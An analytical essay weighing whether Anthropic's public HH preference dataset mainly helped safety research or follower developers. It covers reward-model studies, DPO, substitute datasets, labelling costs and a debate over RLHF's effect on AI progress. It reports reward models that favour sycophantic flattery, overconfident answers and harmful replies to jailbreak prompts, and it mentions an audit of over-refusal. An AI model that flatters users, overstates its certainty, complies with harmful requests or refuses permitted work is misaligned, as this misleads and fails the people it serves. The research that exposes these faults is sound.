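In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, researchers at Berkeley and MIT, studied reward models trained on labels from judges who apply different standards. They proved that when the model can't tell which standard produced which label, ordinary training ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over all the standards. A detailed answer to a criminal request can therefore rank high, because it wins so many comparisons on helpfulness.

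HH suited the experiment because Anthropic had labelled its two halves under different instructions and kept them apart. The team could mix the halves, train reward models without marking which half each pair came from, and check the effect. They tested each reward model on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into doing something harmful, and recorded how often it scored the harmful answer higher. They also measured each model's accuracy on HH's helpful test pairs.

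| Training data | Score used | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful half | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless half | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both halves | Average of a range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both halves | Low end of a range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show results for the team's remedy, a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because the two kinds of judge would disagree about it. Ranking answers by the low end of the range therefore penalises such answers, which cut the failure rate to 13.4% but slightly reduced accuracy. The method didn't require labels showing which half a pair came from. The team tested only the reward models, so it is unknown how much safer an assistant trained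 with this method would be.

By the end of 2023, the Berkeley team could have used BeaverTails instead of HH. BeaverTails has two separate rankings, though it also drew on Anthropic's red-team transcripts. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) uses the team's HH-trained reward model as the starting point for testing another defence against jailbreaks.

### Tracing a reward model's habits to its labels

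When a reward model and its training data are both public, researchers can find odd behaviour in the model and then look for its cause. The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* covers the first step for an open reward model built from GPT-J, an older language model, and trained on HH. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which a person can recognise. The post takes the 2,000 HH pairs with the largest differences in reward, estimates which features mattered most, and switches those off one at a time to measure how the reward changes.

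Some of the habits were plainly undesirable. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" around a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user "you're right" and admitting an error the assistant hadn't made. Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the score. A reader commenting on the post searched the HH training file and found 940 pairs in which only the rejected reply contained "https://", against 199 in which only the chosen one did. Anthropic had reported that workers often preferred replies with broken links, but this count, which nobody outside the company could have made without the file, suggests that replies with links usually lost.

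The method may not have been necessary. Another reader objected that developers already find such habits by reading and editing high-scoring examples. The reward model was also small and weak, and the test prompts were short and artificial, so the model may score ordinary conversations more sensibly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces a more consequential habit to a reward model. Chat models rarely say they are unsure, and in the paper's experiments people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, as often as on emphatically confident ones. The researchers used OpenAssistant's reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying how the answers opened. Answers with plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those with confident openings 0.82, and those with hedged openings, such as "I think it's", −1.86.

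They then searched the four datasets behind that reward model, including HH. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and in direct comparisons raters preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model's bias looks far stronger than the raters'. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.89 points implies that a person would prefer the plain answer more than 99% of the time. Part of the exaggeration may come from testing sentence fragments, which are unlike the training data. The researchers needed both the reward model and the datasets, because the model alone would have revealed the bias but not that human labels were biased in the same direction.

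Some flaws in reward models have sources other than the labels and the crowdworkers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every possible one-token answer with ten open reward models and found biases against certain identity groups, which may be a side effect of harmlessness training. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), showed that the base model also affects which answers a reward model favours. On a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, reward models built from Meta's Llama favoured words such as "freedom", while those built from Google's Gemma favoured words such as "love".

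To check this, the team trained its own reward models from both families on identical data. The gap narrowed with more data, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A developer who downloads a reward model therefore also gets some of the values of the language model it was built on, which may have no connection to the preference data. This safety finding depended on open reward models but did not require HH, since the experiments used Skywork's pairs and another public mixture.

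### DPO and its use of HH

A Stanford team introduced direct preference optimization in May 2023 and tested it on three tasks, two of which used data from safety researchers. The Reddit summarisation task used OpenAI's comparisons, and the single-turn dialogue task used Anthropic's HH dataset. The third task, writing positive film reviews, used preferences generated by a classifier.

HH did not include the model that wrote its replies, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on the chosen replies and then applied DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the replies the crowdworkers had chosen. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that beat those replies, and it did about as well as picking the best of 128 samples, which takes far too much compute for everyday use.

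The dialogue test used the best-of-128 result as a stand-in for RLHF. The team had tried a public model trained with PPO on HH, from the trlX project's examples, but couldn't get it to outperform the base model. The other two tasks compared DPO with PPO directly. In summarisation, DPO's outputs beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons.

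HH made the paper more convincing, but the main claim did not depend on it. The derivation needs no data. HH showed that the method worked on general requests to an assistant, and it gave the researchers a realistic example of a developer with a downloaded file and no access to the original model. Another dataset could have served both purposes, since OpenAssistant's ranked conversations and the Reddit votes in SHP were public by then. If every safety team had kept its comparisons private, the paper would have lost two of its three tests, but the researchers could probably have replaced them within weeks.

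The method mattered much more to later developers than the dialogue experiment did. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO "meaningfully reduces the barrier" to preference training, and within five months Hugging Face had used it to train Zephyr, with UltraFeedback instead of HH. DPO later became a standard stage in open training recipes, and newer variants simplify it further. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) uses one variant, SimPO, which doesn't need the frozen reference model, and again trains on UltraFeedback.

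DPO is a strong example of research helping followers, which supports claim A, but only a small part of the credit belongs to HH. DPO also made safety experiments cheaper. The McGill and Mila audit of HH, for example, used DPO to train the models whose over-refusal it measured.

### Studying a dataset and testing on it

The sycophancy study and the DPO paper used HH for different purposes. Sharma's team studied what the crowdworkers had rewarded, so they might have reached a different conclusion with other labels. The DPO team used HH to test whether an algorithm worked, and a different dataset would have changed the numbers in one experiment but not the argument. Siththaranjan's study falls between the two, since its theory is general but its experiment needed data labelled under two known standards.

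A higher win rate on the DPO paper's dialogue test doesn't mean a safer assistant, though the name of the Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset can make its use as a benchmark look like safety research. The test took its prompts from single-exchange conversations in HH's test set and used GPT-4 as a proxy for human judgements of helpfulness. If any of those prompts were attempts to provoke harm, an answer could beat the one crowdworkers had chosen by complying.

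Only the first kind of use directly supports B2. The audit's survey of citing papers found many examples of the second kind, so citation counts overstate how much people learned about safety from the release. However, a better training algorithm can still help safety researchers later.

### Does a noisy dataset misdirect research?

Critics can argue that HH harmed research. If many of its labels are wrong, researchers who use it to compare algorithms may pick the one that best fits the errors. They may also mistake the habits of a few crowdworkers in 2022 for general human preferences.

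*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the second worry some support. The researchers applied sparse autoencoders to seven preference datasets, looking for differences between paired replies that predict which one people chose. The table shows how some of these features changed a reply's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate |
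|---|---|---|
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 points |

Flippant jokes made replies more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH. A researcher who tests a method only on HH could easily draw a conclusion that doesn't hold elsewhere, and a developer who mixes these datasets is training on contradictory preferences.

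People could discover these problems only because the data was open. Movva and colleagues also used their audit to correct the data, reversing the labels on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had most clearly favoured unsafe answers over refusals. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, up from 8.9%, with no loss elsewhere. The result also helps explain why training on Arena votes had cut Tülu 2's safety score so sharply. Companies' private preference data may have similar faults, but outsiders can't look for them.

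The reply is convincing about auditing, but it doesn't justify releasing the entire dataset. Sharma's team and the McGill and Mila team each examined less than a tenth of HH, and a sample of that size would have exposed most of the same faults. Training experiments such as Siththaranjan's benefit from more data, but probably only slightly.

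## What followers would have done without the releases

Claim A, that the releases mainly helped followers, depends on premise A3, that followers could not soon have got the same benefit elsewhere. According to B3, the help was small or would have come anyway. Release dates largely settle which is right, because a preference dataset only helps a follower who also has a base model worth training, and strong open base models came out after the HH dataset.

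### The substitutes and their dates

When Anthropic published HH in April 2022, developers could download base models such as GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, but nobody built an assistant from them that rivalled the commercial ones. Meta announced the much stronger LLaMA ten months later, on 24 February 2023, and intended it only for approved researchers. The weights leaked within about a week, and by the end of April developers had used LLaMA to build Alpaca, Vicuna, Koala and StableVicuna. The table lists the main alternatives to HH.

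| Public by | Dataset | How well it could replace HH |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Stack Exchange posts and votes | Mostly technical questions, one turn each |
| September 2020 | OpenAI's summary comparisons | Summaries only |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons | Factual questions, one turn each |
| February 2023 | Stanford's SHP | Reddit comments, not an assistant's answers |
| April 2023 | OpenAssistant | Ranked assistant conversations, commercial use allowed |
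| July 2023 | BeaverTails | Safety comparisons, no commercial use |
| October 2023 | UltraFeedback | Large and general, but OpenAI's terms were an obstacle for companies |
| November 2023 | HelpSteer | Human ratings of assistant answers, commercial use allowed |

Followers could run the whole RLHF procedure without data from safety researchers. In early April 2023, Hugging Face released StackLLaMA, a version of LLaMA trained with SFT, a reward model and PPO on Stack Exchange answers and votes. But it answered questions in the style of that site, and a general assistant needed data closer to ordinary conversation.

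OpenAssistant supplied that data in mid-April. More than 13,000 volunteers had contributed to about 161,000 messages in 35 languages, and had ranked competing replies.

### Seven weeks or seven months

If preference data could matter only once a strong open base model existed, HH's head start runs from that model's release to the release of the first adequate substitute for HH. Its length depends on what counts as adequate.

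| What the follower needed | Base model | First substitute | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human preferences | LLaMA, February 2023 | Stack Exchange and SHP | None |
| Ranked assistant conversations | LLaMA, February 2023 | OpenAssistant, April 2023 | About 7 weeks |
| Safety comparisons | LLaMA, February 2023 | BeaverTails, July 2023 | 4 to 5 months |
| A large, general dataset | LLaMA, February 2023 | UltraFeedback, October 2023 | About 7 months |
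| Assistant conversations for a commercial product | MPT-7B, May 2023 | OpenAssistant, April 2023 | None |

The shorter estimate, seven weeks, assumes that OpenAssistant was good enough to replace HH. Its main weakness was its small size, but its several thousand comparisons were enough to provide most of the benefit of a much larger set. It also outperformed HH in Nvidia's reward-model test.

For helpfulness, the shorter estimate seems closer to the truth. The longer one, seven months, assumes that only UltraFeedback could have replaced HH. That is too strict, because a substitute only needed to match HH, and UltraFeedback improved Tülu 2 about three times as much as HH did.

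Safety is different, because OpenAssistant had no separate harmlessness comparisons. BeaverTails had them, but many of its prompts came from Anthropic's red-team transcripts, so without Anthropic's releases it might have come later or looked different. The BeaverTails licence also ruled out commercial use. For a company that wanted to train a separate safety reward model, HH's head start was probably longer than five months.

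Even the seven-month version overstates how long followers could benefit, because for much of 2023 they lacked know-how at least as much as they lacked data. Until DPO appeared at the end of May 2023, using preference pairs usually meant running PPO. According to the Manning edition of Lambert's textbook, open models got strong results from DPO after developers made adjustments, notably lowering learning rates, and Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made preference training "table stakes" for a good release. Those two models came out in October and November 2023.

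The estimate also treats the other release dates as fixed. Without a free dataset from Anthropic, another group might have published comparisons sooner, which would shorten the head start. If every safety team had withheld its data, followers would also have lost OpenAI's two datasets. That loss would barely change the estimate, because volunteers, universities and companies produced the closest substitutes.

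Measuring from April 2022 instead would put HH a year ahead of OpenAssistant. That is reasonable for research, where small models were also useful, but much less so for assistants, since there is little sign that anyone used HH to build a competitive open assistant before LLaMA.

Followers' gains during the head start were also modest. If early 2023 models with good SFT gained about as much from HH as Tülu 2 did, the release made them roughly one benchmark point better than they would have been without it, for between seven weeks and seven months. Models with poor SFT had more to gain, but training on ChatGPT's answers could also have improved them.

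### What it cost to collect new comparisons

A follower could also have paid for its own data. In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025*, Lambert puts human preference data at about $5 to $20 per comparison. At that price, 162,000 new pairs would cost $0.8 million to $3.2 million. A tenth as many would cost $80,000 to $320,000 and would probably give most of the benefit.

Some estimates are far lower. *The Economics of Alignment*, a personal blog post that relies on figures from Google's paper on AI feedback, gives $0.30 to $0.67 per pair, or $49,000 to $109,000 for a dataset the size of HH. This estimate leaves out project management, quality control and the cost of delay.

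Anthropic's spending on its red-team data suggests that overhead explains most of the difference. Crowdworkers' pay came to at least $1.50 a conversation, or about 40 cents a comparison if each conversation yielded the usual four. Engineering and computing bring that to about $4.

Buying data also takes time. The $500,000 contract that Lambert describes as small runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. A new customer must first find a supplier, and suppliers favour large budgets and famous names. A team that started negotiating on the day Meta announced LLaMA might have had usable comparisons by early summer, later than OpenAssistant but well before UltraFeedback.

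Developers who paid for preference data instead of using a free release might also have ended up without a useful dataset. Lambert points out that a team buying this data for the first time may not have its training and evaluation ready, and then has to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. He recalls in Interconnects that Hugging Face, his former employer, "failed on a small paid data contract".

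AI feedback costs under one cent per comparison by Lambert's estimate, so labelling 162,000 pairs would cost less than $1,620. GPT-4 was more expensive in 2023, but even at ten times that price, labelling would have cost about $16,000. The limit was the quality of the feedback, since Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of his course that synthetic data worked in post-training only once GPT-4-class models had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three weeks after LLaMA. Anthropic's use of AI feedback in 2022 suggests that weaker models were good enough for some tasks, but outsiders couldn't download its models.

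These alternatives have since become more attractive. Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost more than $1 million to develop, although the team bought no human data. *The State Of LLMs 2025* reports that turning DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 cost about $294,000, less than Lambert's small data contract. The $294,000 probably leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

### Meta and the groups without a budget

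In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Lambert estimated that Meta paid about $8 million for Llama 2's preference data and that the whole project cost $20 million to $45 million. He had first put the data at about $20 million because he confused prompts with turns. Eight million dollars for 1.4 million comparisons is about $5.60 each. At that price, HH's comparisons would have cost Meta about $940,000, or 2% to 5% of the project's cost.

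Meta would have lost little time without HH. Its own collection overtook HH in size in the sixth week, so waiting to collect as many comparisons itself would have delayed its first reward models by five or six weeks at most. It could have started sooner with fewer comparisons. Other rich companies could buy data as Meta did. The data supplier Scale AI was approaching $1 billion a year in revenue from this kind of work by February 2024, according to Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* (2024).

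Groups without a labelling budget depended more on public data, but the best-known ones had alternatives. CarperAI was already using SHP and OpenAssistant in its reward data for StableVicuna. The Berkeley team built a version of Koala without HH, and crowdworkers slightly preferred it to the version with HH. MosaicML could have used OpenAssistant's conversations for MPT-7B-Instruct, but they came out only three weeks before the model, so MosaicML might have had to postpone the release.

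OpenAssistant also shows that people without much money could collect preference data themselves. Few groups could recruit thousands of volunteers, but followers needed only one group to do it and publish the data.

A3 is therefore mostly false for helpfulness data. It holds best for a small company that wanted harmlessness comparisons for a commercial product in 2023. Such a company would have struggled to replace HH, but the harmless half mainly made its assistant safer, which supports claim B as much as claim A.

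### The argument about RLHF and ChatGPT

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, safety researchers had a similar argument about RLHF as a method. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team that ran the summarisation experiments. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended this work against the charge that it had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Only some of their points apply to released data, because they were discussing the method.

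Christiano and Habryka disagreed first about how much RLHF improves a product. Christiano wrote that imitation works nearly as well and that cruder fixes can deal with many obvious problems. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second was trained with RLHF, and comparisons he had seen suggested that it was modestly better. Habryka replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano thought other differences mattered more: ChatGPT was trained to talk to ordinary users, it was easy to try, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

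Habryka also argued that imitation gives developers less control over what a chatbot must not say. To show what happens without RLHF, he later cited Microsoft's Bing Chat, which called itself Sydney and became notorious in February 2023 for insulting and threatening users. The example is weak evidence. It relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model, and another commenter blamed poor training because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

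For open assistants, later results mostly support Christiano, as SFT improved Tülu 2 far more than any preference dataset did. However, much of the text that followers imitated came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF on comparisons it collected itself. Their success therefore shows that followers could manage without HH, but not that the field could have managed without RLHF.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed over whether someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano considered this certain, and increasingly so as the commercial value of RLHF grew. He thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka objected that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up RLHF between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. He put that gap at a year and a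 half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He also said that Schulman cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if convinced that it would speed up commercialisation.

Habryka's objection is serious for RLHF as a method, because so much of the early work came from one circle of researchers. It is much weaker for the data, because volunteers, a university and a website's users all produced comparisons without Anthropic's help, and most of these were public within weeks of LLaMA. Christiano's replaceability argument is therefore stronger for HH than for RLHF itself.

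Christiano also conceded that safety researchers, himself included, could have waited for others to develop RLHF, because much of the research meant to build on it didn't work well even with GPT-3 and succeeded only with later models. HH was likewise of little use to followers until Meta released LLaMA, so releasing HH in February 2023 would have given them nearly the same benefit.

### From $10 billion to a few weeks

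Habryka's best-known claim was that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was far too high. He argued that if every important event in AI got that much credit, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment.

Habryka based his calculation on a guess that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion and could vary by about half from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, to the success of particular products. ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20% of this amount to reach $10 billion.

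Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was counting so broadly, and accepted that an increase of 2% to 5% was plausible. He also corrected the adding-up argument in Habryka's favour. Independent effects combine through their squares, so a hundred events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion would produce a typical variation of only $100 billion:

$$\sqrt{100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2} = \$100\text{ billion}$$

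After this exchange, Christiano's and Habryka's estimates were much closer than the headline figure suggests. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work, by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI and saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought AGI forward by a few days. All these figures are informed guesses, and none measures the effect of releasing a dataset.

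The $10 billion doesn't apply to HH, since Anthropic's dataset didn't produce ChatGPT. To extend the argument to HH, a critic would have to show that open assistants trained on it attracted investment that other open assistants would not have. Because substitutes followed so soon, that extra investment is probably tiny.

Habryka also worried that ChatGPT would draw more companies into the race, including some less careful than the existing leaders, and make regulation harder. This worry fits released data better, because a public dataset is meant to help followers, so any harm it does probably comes from increasing the number of developers. HH may have made it slightly easier to join the race, but for most purposes it saved developers only weeks, which is too little to explain why so many joined.

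They also disagreed about whether a speed-up is bad. Christiano argued that holding back RLHF would make people underestimate AI for longer and make later progress faster and more abrupt. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once researchers could study systems close to being dangerous. This defence hardly applies to HH, because a follower's 2023 chatbot revealed nothing about the frontier that ChatGPT hadn't already shown. It is more relevant to whether helping followers did harm.

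### Assessments since the argument

Later writers have mostly agreed with Habryka about the importance of RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* (2023) argues that RLHF has undergone a "capabilities capture", in which its contribution to capabilities has become more prominent than that to safety.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen goes further in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He credits RLHF with a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch because it made the chatbot polite enough for users, governments and the press. He concludes from the 2023 debate that alignment techniques in general speed up the arrival of AGI by making AI systems more acceptable as products. This is a plausible account of how safety work becomes commercially valuable, but Nielsen doesn't say how much later the same products would have arrived without that work, which was Christiano's main point.

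Nielsen proposes asking whether any given safety project makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. The result for HH is mixed. Publishing it gave outsiders preference data of a kind that only a few companies had, and researchers used it to expose faults in preference training. But followers also used it to build more chatbots, which isn't the kind of capacity Nielsen has in mind.

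It is easier to judge whether developers starting now could replace the releases. Interconnects summarises how two Chinese laboratories trained open models in early 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 went from SFT to reinforcement learning on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks. GLM-5 went through separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic work and general behaviour. Human preferences could still play a part in the general round, but a laboratory that can run such a pipeline can also generate or buy its own comparisons, so it would lose almost nothing if HH were withdrawn today.
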